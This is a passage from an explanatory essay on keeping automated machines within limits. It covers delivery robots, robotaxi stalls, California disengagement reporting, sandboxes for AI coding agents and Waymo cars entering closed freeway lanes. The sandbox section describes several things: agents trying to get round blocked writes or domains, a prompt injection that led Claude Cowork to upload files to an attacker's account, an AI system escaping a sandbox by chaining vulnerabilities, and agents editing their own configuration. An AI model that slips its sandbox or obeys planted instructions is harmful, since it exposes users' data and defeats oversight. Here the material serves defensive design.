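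Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, blamed "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks". He said the robot was not making a delivery at the time, and that Coco's robots had been crossing the same tracks several times a day. The robot broke down where standing still is dangerous, but nothing in this account suggests that it had left its permitted area or that its aim had changed.

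Hansen also said that human "safety pilots" monitor the robots in real time. The published statement doesn't explain what the pilots did during those 15 minutes. They may have noticed the failure at once but been unable to move the robot, since remote control is little use if the wheels or their motors don't work. In that case, they could only have sent someone to lift it off the tracks or warned the railway. A company can prepare to do both without relying on the robot.

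Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter answer for cars, narrowing the ODD to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end at an acceptable level of risk. Applied to delivery robots, that rule would probably exclude level crossings, even though a robot normally clears one in seconds. The company would then lose every customer it can reach only by crossing the tracks. A less restrictive rule would allow the crossing only if a staff member can get there quickly or the railway has agreed to take the company's calls.

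Jimmy Patronis, a member of Congress from Florida, asked the National Transportation Safety Board whether anyone was required to report the collision. He noted that the robot was small relative to the train and that a similar collision could be far more severe (Patronis, 2026). A driverless car stopped on the same crossing would be much heavier and might have people inside.

### The San Francisco blackout

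By contrast, most of the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 could still move. A power cut had put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

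Long delays can build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than a remote team can answer them. Suppose the team can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The queue grows by 2 cars a minute, so after an hour it holds 120, and the next car to join waits 12 minutes. The waiting cars then slow the traffic around them. A company that sizes its team for ordinary days assumes that cars will need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

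Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. This could have delayed answers even when an assistant was free. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its own account. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car separately.

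Waymo suspended its service shortly after 7 that evening, according to Mission Local (2025). It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. For many cars, pulling over from the start would have been a better fallback than waiting in the lane.

Waymo's main technical fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. This is a reasonable response to a queue of requests, but it means the cars will cross some junctions where they would previously have asked first. Waymo changed its own safeguard in this way without moving any mapped boundary.

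### California's disengagement reports

The largest public record of what automated cars do near their limits came from California, which began requiring disengagement reports in 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the former rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, the term covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

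Each company filed an annual report listing the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. For every disengagement, the company had to state the type of road, whether a driver was present, and who or what ended autonomous driving, and explain the cause in plain language.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads from December 1, 2024 to November 30, 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's 4,498,066 miles, of which about 12% were driverless. But the previous year's total was less than half that of the year before, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025), so the doubling looks more like a recovery than steady growth.

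The rates below are calculated from the DMV's figures for three companies, as given in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 0.16 |
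| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 0.52 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 15.5 |

Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro "was unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements in 2025, so some of the distances were presumably much longer. But its rate did get worse from the previous year, when it had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. At that rate it would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage. It had 244, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Harder routes, new software or more cautious test drivers could each explain it, with different implications for safety.

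Zoox's rate is uncertain simply because it is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, that count is compatible with a true average between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. Zoox probably had a lower rate than Waymo, but the DMV says, with good reason, that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

### What the reports cannot show

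The Robot Report, a robotics news site, pointed out that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement. In its report for 2016, Waymo explained that its test drivers took control as often as they felt necessary, including for a more comfortable ride, and that its system also handed over control many times for reasons other than "failures". Waymo recorded and reviewed the takeovers made at a driver's discretion. Another company could apply the same legal definition and report many more disengagements.

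A company that wants a better published rate can improve its cars, test them on easier roads, classify more takeovers as routine, or tell its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Companies therefore have an incentive to delay interventions, even though this makes testing more dangerous.

The reports also left out a great deal of driving, because companies didn't have to include driving on private roads or in other states, simulations, or systems below level 3. Most importantly, they didn't have to report disengagements in deployed service, so the rule didn't require Waymo to report any deployed robotaxis that stalled during the blackout.

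Disengagement reports often describe causes too briefly to be useful. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined the reports from 2022 and 2023. It found that human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements, sometimes as a precaution. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, because companies reused the same wording.

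Khan and colleagues sorted the known causes into seven categories. Prediction errors, mostly misjudging what other road users will do, accounted for about 24%, followed by planning (21%), system faults (17%), perception (17%), control (11%), localisation (9%) and causes outside the driving system (1%). They stress that these categories mostly describe what the system did badly, not root causes.

None of the seven categories is for leaving the ODD, so their analysis can't show how many disengagements happened at an operational boundary. A mapping error might have put a car outside its ODD or misplaced a lane marking well inside it. "Heavy rain" could mean that the rain exceeded the car's limit or that the driver was nervous. Some companies did identify ODD exits. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study, covering 2014 to 2018, that excluded disengagements caused by the car being outside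 its ODD, along with several other groups. That study also had to discard about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements because two companies had described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". Any statewide count of ODD exits would therefore be unreliable.

Motives are even harder to determine from the reports. Suppose a company changes its planner to give speed more weight, and a car starts cutting close to a closed lane until the test driver takes over. The entry might read "motion planning issue", but an ordinary programming error could produce the same entry. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the planner's weights from before and after the change, which the reports never included.

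### The measures that replace them

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in its April 2026 rules because, in California DMV's words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had argued that the old system led companies to report routine events with no bearing on safety. The main replacements are these:

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployed level 3 cars |
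| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it | Driverless tests, and deployed level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Tests only |
| Miles travelled | Total distance driven, to allow rates | Tests and deployed service |

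Companies also report collisions, and they must pass on any notice police issue when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. Police have been able to issue these notices since July 2026. Monthly testing reports were due to begin on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports on deployed service were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

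These measures fix several of the old problems. Hard braking has a numerical threshold, so a company has little room to decide what counts, and it must report what the car's system detected as the reason for braking, even if that was "no recognized object". For system failures, a company can no longer leave out an event because a simulation suggested that nothing bad would have happened, though it still has to judge whether there was a malfunction.

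Immobilisation reports extend to deployed robotaxis and cover the kind of harm seen in San Francisco. A company must record how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked a fire or police station or an emergency scene, and whether another of its cars was stuck within 50 metres. The report also has a field for cars stopped on rail tracks.

But the definition would miss much of what happened in the blackout. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote assistant and then drives on by itself may not count as immobilised, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. The form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of moving a car, though, so companies may interpret this differently. Of the more than 1,500 stalls that night, only the 63 or more in which people retrieved the car by hand would certainly count.

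The new reports may also contain less about operational boundaries than the old ones did, because companies report a system failure only when something malfunctions. If a test driver takes over because a working car is about to leave its ODD, the company has no system failure to report. Under the old rule, that takeover could count as a disengagement if safety required it. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists nine cause codes, including weather, construction and loss of communication, but none for an ODD exit.

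The DMV can still ask a company about driving outside the ODD and can suspend its driverless testing permit for doing so. But it first has to learn of the incident, usually from the police, another agency, the public or the company itself.

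## Sandboxes: perimeters for software agents

Stopping a software agent at its boundary is usually safer than stopping a car. An operating system can block a file write before anything changes, whereas a stopped car can obstruct a road. But a program can act in far more ways than a car can, and the boundary has to cover all of them.

### One file write and one network request

Take the programming agent whose boundary is one project folder. Its model proposes a shell command that runs the project's tests and saves a report. The agent's software first checks its permission rules, then starts the command inside the sandbox.

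To write to the disk, the test program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The kernel finds the file that the requested path leads to and checks it against the restrictions on the program. It allows the write if the file is in the project folder and otherwise returns an error, leaving the file unchanged. Any program that the test program starts inherits the same restrictions, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains for the company's programming agent, Codex.

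Suppose the tests also try to download a package. Egress control, the network half of the boundary, governs that request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that gives the process no direct connection to the internet. The process can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the name of the requested server with a list of approved domains, then passes the request on, blocks it, or prompts the user for a decision if it has no rule for the domain.

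An agent can mistake a sandbox's refusal for an ordinary fault. In the test environment of *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict limits, a forbidden write produces the same error as a read-only disk, and a blocked domain returns the standard web error 403. An agent trying to finish a task may try to get round either one. Claude Code partly allows for this by prompting the model to analyse what went wrong after a sandbox failure and letting it ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user has to approve the request, and a setting removes the option.

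Restricting only file access or only network access gives little protection. A program with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and a program that is cut off from the network but can write to system files may be able to change them to restore its access.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

A process sandbox, such as bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS, adds rules to an ordinary program. The agent's commands still share a kernel with everything else on the host computer. If the permitted system calls can reach a bug in that kernel, the sandboxed program is, in gVisor's words, "only one system call away from host compromise".

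A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of the running processes and the network. It looks like a separate computer from inside, but containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one affects them all, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

gVisor, an open-source system, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This inner kernel, the Sentry, intercepts each system call and handles it in its own code. If a program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the question. The Sentry does make some calls to the host, but only from a short list, and it never passes the program's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which have no code in common.

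A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on hardware that is partly simulated. A program called a hypervisor controls what passes between the virtual machine and the host. A microVM such as Firecracker is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate start-up times for all four:

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Main inconvenience |
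|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The kernel | 30 ms | Each tool may need its own exceptions |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel | 300 ms | Someone has to build and maintain an image |
| gVisor | Indirect use of the kernel, through the Sentry | 200 ms | Programs can't use features that the Sentry lacks |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware, through a hypervisor | 100 ms | It needs its own memory and its own system |

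These rough figures come from researchers who built a competing process sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's startup time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The differences matter most if the agent gets a fresh sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, a 300-millisecond startup would add 9 seconds of waiting per minute, while a 30-millisecond startup would add less than one. An agent that keeps one container open for a whole session waits for startup only once.

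Once the program is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. In Wang and Zheng's database test, Docker reached about 76% of the speed measured without isolation. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, gVisor does not slow plain memory access but does slow programs that make many system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and a slowdown of 20 to 40% when reading files in sequence. The language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice either delay.

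The four are hard to rank by security. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard, but gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine is only as secure as the host software it exposes, some of which can be more complex than a simple system call. A capable agent can escape even a well-designed sandbox, as an OpenAI system did by chaining several vulnerabilities. For most users, though, the bigger problem is having no sandbox at all.

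*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use AI coding agents and found that only 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. The 33 current and former users complained most about getting network connections to work, setting up their tools again, and sharing files with the host. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited largely through personal and university contacts. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the rate among all users of coding agents may well be lower. But Codex turns its sandbox on by default, so some respondents may have been using one without knowing it.

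### Files and destinations

The owner has to make openings in even the strongest isolation for the agent to be useful. Prasakis's own microVM sandbox automatically gives the agent access to the user's current folder, and Prasakis openly accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything there.

File permissions can further restrict an agent's access. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The third option helps prevent accidental deletion, though an agent that can edit a file can presumably still empty it.

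Some files inside the permitted folder need extra protection because they control the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps its settings folder and the project's version-control records read-only even when the rest of the workspace is writable. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that a session that can write to its own configuration can leave behind settings that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program. Anthropic's tool for sandboxing all of Claude Code automatically protects many such files. On Linux, the tool fixes the list of protected files at launch, so Anthropic advises users to review whatever an unattended session created after that.

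The principle of least privilege is that an agent should have only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this necessary, but someone has to write the policy, and an agent's next step is often unknown until the model generates it. Access needs also change during a task. Installing packages requires the network, for instance, but running tests on them usually doesn't. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can reach the network, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

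A list of approved domains gives only coarse control, because most web traffic is encrypted. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the server's name but does not decrypt the contents, so it cannot distinguish reading a page from uploading a file to the same site. A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules, such as allowing downloads from one part of a site and refusing uploads. But every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything those programs send.

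Checking servers by name is also risky, because whoever controls a name can change the numerical address it translates to after the check. Wang and Zheng's sandbox looks up each approved name once, at the start, and lets the program connect only to the addresses it finds. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses inside the user's network, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without removing it.

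Another approach is to divide a task so that no part has all the abilities an attack needs. Data theft by prompt injection generally requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can run the task as a chain of separate programs with different limits. The program that reads untrusted text has no network connection, and the program with a connection never reads that text directly. They acknowledge that the first program can still influence what it passes down the chain, and that the chain's author has to find a sensible division.

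### Keys kept outside the sandbox

A credential is a password, key or token that an outside system requires before it accepts a request. If the agent has no credential for a company's customer database, the database rejects its login, regardless of why the agent tried.

Withholding one key from an agent protects against harm from very different causes. A careless user might paste in a stranger's instructions telling the agent to collect the computer's passwords and send them away. An attacker might plant the same instructions in a file. Or, without anyone intending harm, the model might change the live database as the quickest way to repair a fault. Training and filters depend on recognising each of these actions as wrong, whereas a missing key works without that recognition.

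The agent may still need to use an outside service, so designers put the key in a broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds it to approved requests. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code does this for Git, the system programmers use to store and share code:

1. The agent's Git program sends its request to a proxy, with a limited credential that works only there.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example that the agent is sending code only to the branch it has been assigned.
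3. The proxy attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub, the code-hosting service.

A broker prevents theft of the real token by never giving the agent a copy. But without the check against the broker's rules in the second step, the agent could still use the broker to do anything the token permits.

The limited credential must also be one whose loss the owner can tolerate. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read the key that connects an environment to OpenAI's service, so OpenAI restricts that key to making the connection. The document adds that a secrets manager, a protected store for passwords, doesn't help if the owner copies the secret into the sandbox. Codex's cloud version lets setup programs use secrets but removes those secrets before the agent starts.

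### Anthropic's three designs

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic compares how it contains three of its products. Willison (2026), a software developer, complained on his blog that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and welcomed this account as an exception. It is still a company's description of its own products, though it includes several failures.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last only for the session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. The user faces little risk, but the agent can't work on the user's own files in place. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's systems and keeping customers' sessions apart.

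**A sandbox on the developer's machine.** To be useful, Claude Code needs access to the developer's files and tools. It originally let the agent read freely but asked for approval before every write, shell command or network connection. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added a process sandbox where the agent can work largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

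That figure measures interruptions, which are related to safety but not the same thing. An agent that used to ask 100 questions now asks 16, and a larger share of those concern a real crossing of the boundary. The remaining weakness is that a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a planted instruction or a hurried approval can get a command to run without protection.

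Claude Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge shell commands. So it put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model and the user outside, but left the code the agent runs inside. It also moved out the local connectors linking the agent to other programs, partly because some of them had to work with software on the host. Anthropic says the first change had minimal effect on security, which is plausible because the virtual machine still confines the agent's code. The connectors are a larger exception to that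 confinement, since they now run like any other software the user installs. Anthropic redrew the perimeter to make the product more reliable, not in response to an attacker or a misbehaving model.

### Defaults in other coding agents

Many users never change a default, so the starting settings largely determine what their agents can reach. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI differ from Claude Code, and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the most permissive of the three:

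| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | Gemini CLI with the macOS sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns the sandbox on | The user | It is on by default | The user |
| Where commands can write | The current folder | The workspace and temporary folders | The project folder |
| Network access | Approved domains only | Off | Open |

Gemini CLI's default macOS profile gives an agent broad read access. It can stop the agent from damaging files elsewhere on the computer, but not from reading a private file and sending it over the network. Google offers stricter profiles, along with gVisor on Linux, which it calls the strongest isolation available. The user has to select gVisor by name because Gemini CLI doesn't detect it.

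Codex recommends read-only mode for any folder without version control, presumably because changes there are harder to undo. In some setups, it stays read-only until the user says they trust the folder.

An organisation can replace these defaults. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex under settings that they cannot override. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for anything unfamiliar. However, the company lets some common commands, such as those that only read a system's status, run outside the sandbox without approval. For Claude Code, an administrator can enforce the built-in sandbox through central settings. Employees can bypass a container unless the organisation also stops them from running the program outside it.

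### What failed

In one failure, data leaked to an approved destination. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers because the model runs there. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a workspace file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on that same service. The sandbox worked as designed, and its proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list.

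Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request made with anyone else's key fails. The company used to treat an approved domain as a place the agent may contact, and now treats it as permission to use every function available there. Many useful sites accept uploads, including the code-hosting and document services that agents need most. The owner therefore has to consider what a stranger could do with an account on each approved domain.

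In the other failure, Claude Code acted on a folder's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. The program prompted the user to decide whether to trust the folder, but it had already processed material from the folder by the time the user could answer. In reference monitor terms, the check was not always invoked. The program now waits for the user's answer.

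Anthropic notes that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor all held up, but the proxy it wrote itself did not. Widely used isolation tools have survived years of attacks, unlike a company's own connecting code, so the newest parts deserve the most testing.

Isolation also created a problem that Anthropic had not planned for. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, so the software cannot monitor what the agent does inside it. Administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

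An agent's logs can add context that endpoint tools lack. At OpenAI, an endpoint alert shows that Codex did something unusual, and Codex's logs then show what the user asked for, what someone approved and which connections the proxy refused. Such logs are only as reliable as the software that writes them, so Tracekit, the logging system behind *Tracekit Box*, records each of the agent's tool calls through a signing program that the agent cannot reach.

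### How a sandbox differs from a geofence

A sandbox can come much closer than a geofence to complete mediation, which means checking every relevant action before it takes effect. An ordinary program can open a file or a connection only through the kernel, so the kernel is a natural place to check these actions. The position error and braking distance in the geofence's trigger-distance formula would both be zero for a sandbox.

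Delay has an equivalent in sandboxes, because a program with several parts running at once might change a request after the sandbox has checked it but before the kernel carries it out. Wang and Zheng's sandbox deals with this for network connections by copying the destination, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection on the program's behalf.

A sandbox can control only the actions that pass through its checkpoint. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing works only if every action does. Claude Code's connectors to other software, for example, run on the host outside its built-in sandbox unless the user puts the whole program inside a stronger boundary. Even gVisor and virtual machines leave some channels open. For example, one program can still work out another program's secrets from that program's effects on shared hardware.

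Like the barrier on the delivery robot, a sandbox rule works the same way whatever the machine's goal. Prasakis therefore treats the agent as an adversary and considers the reason it turned hostile irrelevant.

The weak point of a sandbox is how much it permits. A person can look at a geofence on a map and see where the robot may go, but a sandbox's permissions are harder to review. The environment in *Permission Denied* blocks everything except 205 approved domains, which is strict by ordinary standards. If each domain offered only 50 functions, the agent could still call more than 10,000, not counting the different inputs it could send to each, and nobody reviews that many functions one by one.

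A new goal matters more for a software agent than for a delivery robot. A robot that has worked in one district for a year has probably covered most of its pavements, so a new goal will mostly send it down familiar ones. A software agent may have used only a tiny part of what its sandbox allows, because its earlier tasks never required the rest. A new goal can lead it to use functions that nobody has seen it use, and Anthropic finds that more capable models are better at discovering such routes to a goal.

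## Limits that compete with other aims: Waymo and closed freeway lanes

A machine can cross a limit when one of its existing aims briefly outweighs that limit. Waymo offered this as a possible explanation after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026. The company changed the software and returned to freeways, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

### From Phoenix to a recall

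The first incidents happened in Phoenix, where Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. This is according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

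On May 18, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes where construction was under way by driving between the cones that separated them from open lanes. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo could identify and address the root causes.

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that had the company's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns all of these vehicles and could update their software itself, so nobody had to take one to a garage. It began the updates on June 16, started to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

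Passengers waited longer for freeway rides, which returned in Phoenix on July 29 and were due to follow "soon" in Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

### Two explanations for one defect

According to Waymo's report, a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because it fails to recognise the zone, because it is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

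A car that fails to recognise a closure would presumably have stayed out if it had interpreted the signs and cones correctly. The report describes the Phoenix entries as this kind of error. For the seven cars in the Bay Area, it gives both explanations but doesn't say which cars each one applies to.

The priority explanation allows for a car that recognised the closure and went in anyway because its software gave more importance to avoiding a hazard. The report mentions no false order from an intruder and no new instruction from a dispatcher or passenger. The conflict was between two aims the designers had all along, avoiding hazards and staying out of construction zones.

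This fits the term "change of motivation" only loosely. The software's weights may have been the same on May 18 as on any other night, and the traffic may have brought them into conflict for the first time. The report doesn't settle this, because it doesn't name the other hazards and Waymo left the form's box for the cause blank.

### How a planner could choose the closed lane

A simple planner that scores paths can produce either failure. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling beside a coned-off lane when a lorry starts to merge into its path. Staying in its own lane costs H points, for the risk from the lorry. Moving through the cones costs C points if the lane really is closed, and the planner puts the probability of that at p. The expected cost of moving over is therefore pC, and the car enters the closed lane when

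pC < H

| Situation | p | C | pC | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lorry | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0 | Stays out |
| Lorry merging | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Stays out |
| Lorry, closure poorly recognised | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Enters |
| Lorry, closure given too little weight | 0.9 | 25 | 22.5 | 30 | Enters |
| Lorry, a little of both | 0.6 | 45 | 27 | 30 | Enters |

The last row shows how "and/or" could be literally true, because the car drives through the cones only when both weaknesses are present. It would have stayed out with p at 0.6 and C at 100, or with p at 0.9 and C at 45.

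A video of the car would look much the same in all three rows where the car enters, so an investigator would need the values of p and C from the car's logs to tell them apart.

Testing on a quiet road would miss the problem, because with no lorry H is zero and even a C of 25 keeps the car out of the closed lane. The delivery robot in the earlier penalty example passed its tests for a similar reason, but that robot crossed only after the company changed a weight, whereas other traffic alone is enough to make the car enter the lane.

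All of this is inferred from one phrase, and nothing in the report shows that Waymo's planner adds up penalties like this. A fixed ranking of rules, with hazard avoidance above closures, could have the same effect, as could a neural network trained on few examples of closures.

Making C enormous would be a poor fix, because the car should swerve into an empty closed lane if someone runs into the road and it can't brake in time. A very large C would also make the car too cautious, as with the delivery robot's 1,000-point penalty. One stray cone could keep the car out of a lane that is almost certainly open.

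It seems better to rank the aims, with avoiding an imminent collision above respecting a closure, and respecting a closure above saving time or giving a smooth ride. The car could then usually just brake and let the lorry in.

Even a justified swerve would explain only the first few seconds in the closed lane. The defect also includes continuing to drive "at speed", so something else must have gone wrong after the cars entered the zone. They may still have failed to recognise it, or the software may have had no good way to get them out.

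### The software remedy

The version of the report filed with NHTSA on June 17 promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but gave little detail, and the July version is more specific. The table explains its main changes using the lorry example. The weaknesses in the last column are inferences.

| Change | Intended effect | When it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Raises p | The signs or cones are unusual or hard to see |
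| More appropriate priority for zones over other hazards | Raises C relative to H | The car doesn't recognise the zone |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Reduces the harm after entry | The car has no suspicion that it is in one |
| Better identification of pre-planned zones | Keeps the car away from the closure | The closure is unplanned, or the crew starts early |
| More remote assistance | Helps a car that is already inside | The connection fails, or nobody is free |

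The speed change looks the most robust of the changes inside the car, because it needs only weak evidence. Slowing down does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so the software can do it at a much lower value of p than it would need for an emergency stop. It also matters a great deal to anyone working in the lane, because a car braking at 6 m/s² takes about 70 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour but only about 10 metres from 25, not counting any delay.

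The priority change does not by itself help a car with a very low p. If p is 0.02, C has to exceed 1,500 to keep the car out of the closed lane in the lorry example, and a C that large would cause the trouble with stray cones. The remedy therefore depends heavily on recognition, although information about pre-planned zones can keep a car away from a closure that its cameras would have missed.

### Back in the closed lanes

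On November 5, three robotaxis entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The officers were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the traffic behind it. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the robotaxi briefly went onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

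A traffic break is a harder limit for a car to recognise than a row of cones because no map shows it, it moves, and it consists entirely of other vehicles. An emergency geofence closes a fixed area, so it would describe a traffic break poorly. Waymo's summer update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the report, the improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The published accounts don't specify whether the patrol cars on Interstate 280 were near one. If they weren't, the improvement may never have applied. The accounts also don't establish whether the car treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake, which would again put an ordinary aim ahead of a limit.

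There were other incidents. Waymo's second freeway recall lists eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers. In May, the company had restricted freeway driving the day after its cars drove through the cones, but in November its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes four days after the Route 101 incident.

According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV's November 11 freeway ban applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The order became public on November 17. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the Route 101 entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred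 from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

The autumn events show that the summer remedy was not enough, though it may still have helped. Waymo recorded 13 entries between April 11 and May 18, and 11 between October 1 and November 9. Those totals are hard to compare without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. If they had passed five times as many in the autumn, the rate of entries per closure would have fallen considerably.

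### Nobody hurt

Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV had flagged caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated". In earlier disputes it also pointed to its overall crash record. Potter reports the company's figures, which cover all the miles its vehicles have driven without a human driver: 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles.

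Those impressive figures matter for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the roads, but they don't measure whether the cars respect closures. A robotaxi that drives the whole length of a work zone without hitting anything slightly improves the company's crash rate, because it adds miles and no crashes. The figures also cover every kind of road, and closed freeway lanes can account for only a tiny share of the miles, so even a serious weakness there would barely change the overall figures.

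The absence of injuries is also weak evidence, because there have been so few entries. If each entry had a 10% chance of hurting someone, 11 entries would still cause no injuries about 31% of the time. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but several cars may have entered the same closure on the same night, which would make the evidence even weaker.

A better measure would be the number of entries divided by the number of closures the cars passed. Eleven entries would be a rate of one in a thousand if the cars passed 11,000 closures, but one in a hundred if they passed 1,100. The same rate for human drivers, who also sometimes enter closed lanes, would be a useful comparison. Waymo could do poorly on this measure despite its good crash record.

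### Fixing the planner or taking away the freeway

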